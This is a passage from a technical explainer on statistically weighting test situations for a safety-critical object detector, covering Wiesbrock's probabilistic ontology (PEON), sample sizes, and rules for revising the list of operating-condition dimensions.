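The weights need as much care as the failure rates. In its general form, CUBICS calculates how likely a situation is by multiplying the probabilities of its value on each dimension, which assumes the dimensions are independent. If snow falls in 5 per cent of operating hours and 70 per cent of hours are warm, multiplication gives snow in warm weather a probability of 3.5 per cent, although the two don't occur together.

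In September 2026 Wiesbrock proposed a way to model such dependencies, the probabilistically extended ontology, or PEON. It adds a probability for each combination of values to an ontology of the ODD. Engineers don't have to supply all these probabilities. They enter how often each value occurs on its own, which they can often get from weather services or railway statistics, and add rules for the dependencies. Software then finds a joint distribution that keeps the individual frequencies and fits the rules as closely as possible. In the snow example, the rule "no snow when warm" gives:

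| | Snow | No snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| Warm | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Total | 5% | 95% | 100% |

The engineer models looser dependencies in a similar way. For example, temperature tends to follow a curve over the day, so the engineer enters the curve and a noise level that sets how closely the temperatures follow it. The software turns the finished model into a Bayesian network and draws test situations from it in realistic proportions. Wiesbrock demonstrates this with a railway line that has signals, weather, a station and two level crossings with cars.

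The model can also help the team decide when to stop testing. Suppose the permitted failure rate is 1 per cent, and the team expects the true rate to be about half that. If it accepts a 5 per cent risk of rejecting a good detector and a 5 per cent risk of accepting a bad one, Wiesbrock's formula gives about 3,130 representative tests. That is about ten times the 299 tests needed for the failure-free demonstration, but a good detector would pass 95 per cent of the time rather than 22 per cent.

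Old results stay useful when the profile changes, because the team can assign each old test to a class in the model and weight the results by the new probabilities. If rainy nights rise from 2 to 8 per cent of use, the estimate for the detector with 2 failures in 20 tests rises from 0.81 to 1.6 per cent without new tests. Those 20 tests also contribute four times as much to the standard error, about 0.6 percentage points instead of 0.15, so rainy nights get higher priority in the test plan.

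Wiesbrock reports that in earlier experiments even rough statistical models gave significantly better results than combinatorial test selection. The PEON itself has so far been applied only to a simplified railway example, and a comparison with conventional methods is still to come. Sampling conditions from it as often as they naturally occur would put only 20 of 1,000 tests in rain at night, so a team that cares about severity may prefer to take only the weights from the model.

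### Revising the list of dimensions

Moving tests between situations takes little work compared with changing the list of dimensions, so changes to the list should require stronger evidence.

A team should add a dimension if it explains failures that the existing situations do not. It can check this without relabelling everything. Suppose several failures in the random reserve seem to involve water drops on the lens. The team can label just 60 failures and 60 successes, all from rainy scenes so that rain itself does not confound the comparison. If there are drops in 18 of the failures and 6 of the successes, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 100 comparisons. The team should then confirm the effect on new recordings, which the lidar study did not do when its experts accepted traffic density. It can avoid doubling the whole list by applying the new dimension only to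 rainy situations.

Wiesbrock recommends splitting a value into finer classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one, but he concedes that nobody can do this systematically with realistic resources. In practice, a team can split a value when two parts of it clearly differ and the difference would change a decision. If the detector fails in 6 of 150 tests in light rain and 24 of 150 in heavy rain, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 comparisons. The team might then restrict driving in heavy rain only. If the counts were 13 and 17, a split would halve the evidence for each value with no benefit.

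The team should merge two values of a condition only if it has evidence that they are similar. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because one failure in 20 tests and two in 20 are compatible with very different true rates. The team should decide beforehand how large a difference it could tolerate, then check that the results rule out a larger one and that failures under both values do similar harm. It should keep the original labels so that it can undo the merger. Some values must stay separate even if their average is acceptable. Wiesbrock describes a system that is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the two groups are the same size, the average roughly meets the requirement, but the system misses dark-skinned people twice as often as allowed.

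A low failure rate in a situation is a reason to run fewer tests there, but not to drop the dimension. The team can drop a dimension if changing its value makes no practical difference to failures or harm in any well-tested combination with the other dimensions. Looking at each dimension alone isn't enough, as the example of clothing and background showed. The team can also drop a dimension if the ODD now allows only one of its values, or if a hardware change has made the dimension irrelevant. The team should keep recording a dropped dimension wherever labelling it takes no extra work, and test it again after retraining, a change of sensor or a move to a new city.

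Whenever the list changes, the team should recalculate its earlier estimates with the new situations. Otherwise, an apparent improvement from one month to the next could come from the new list rather than the detector.
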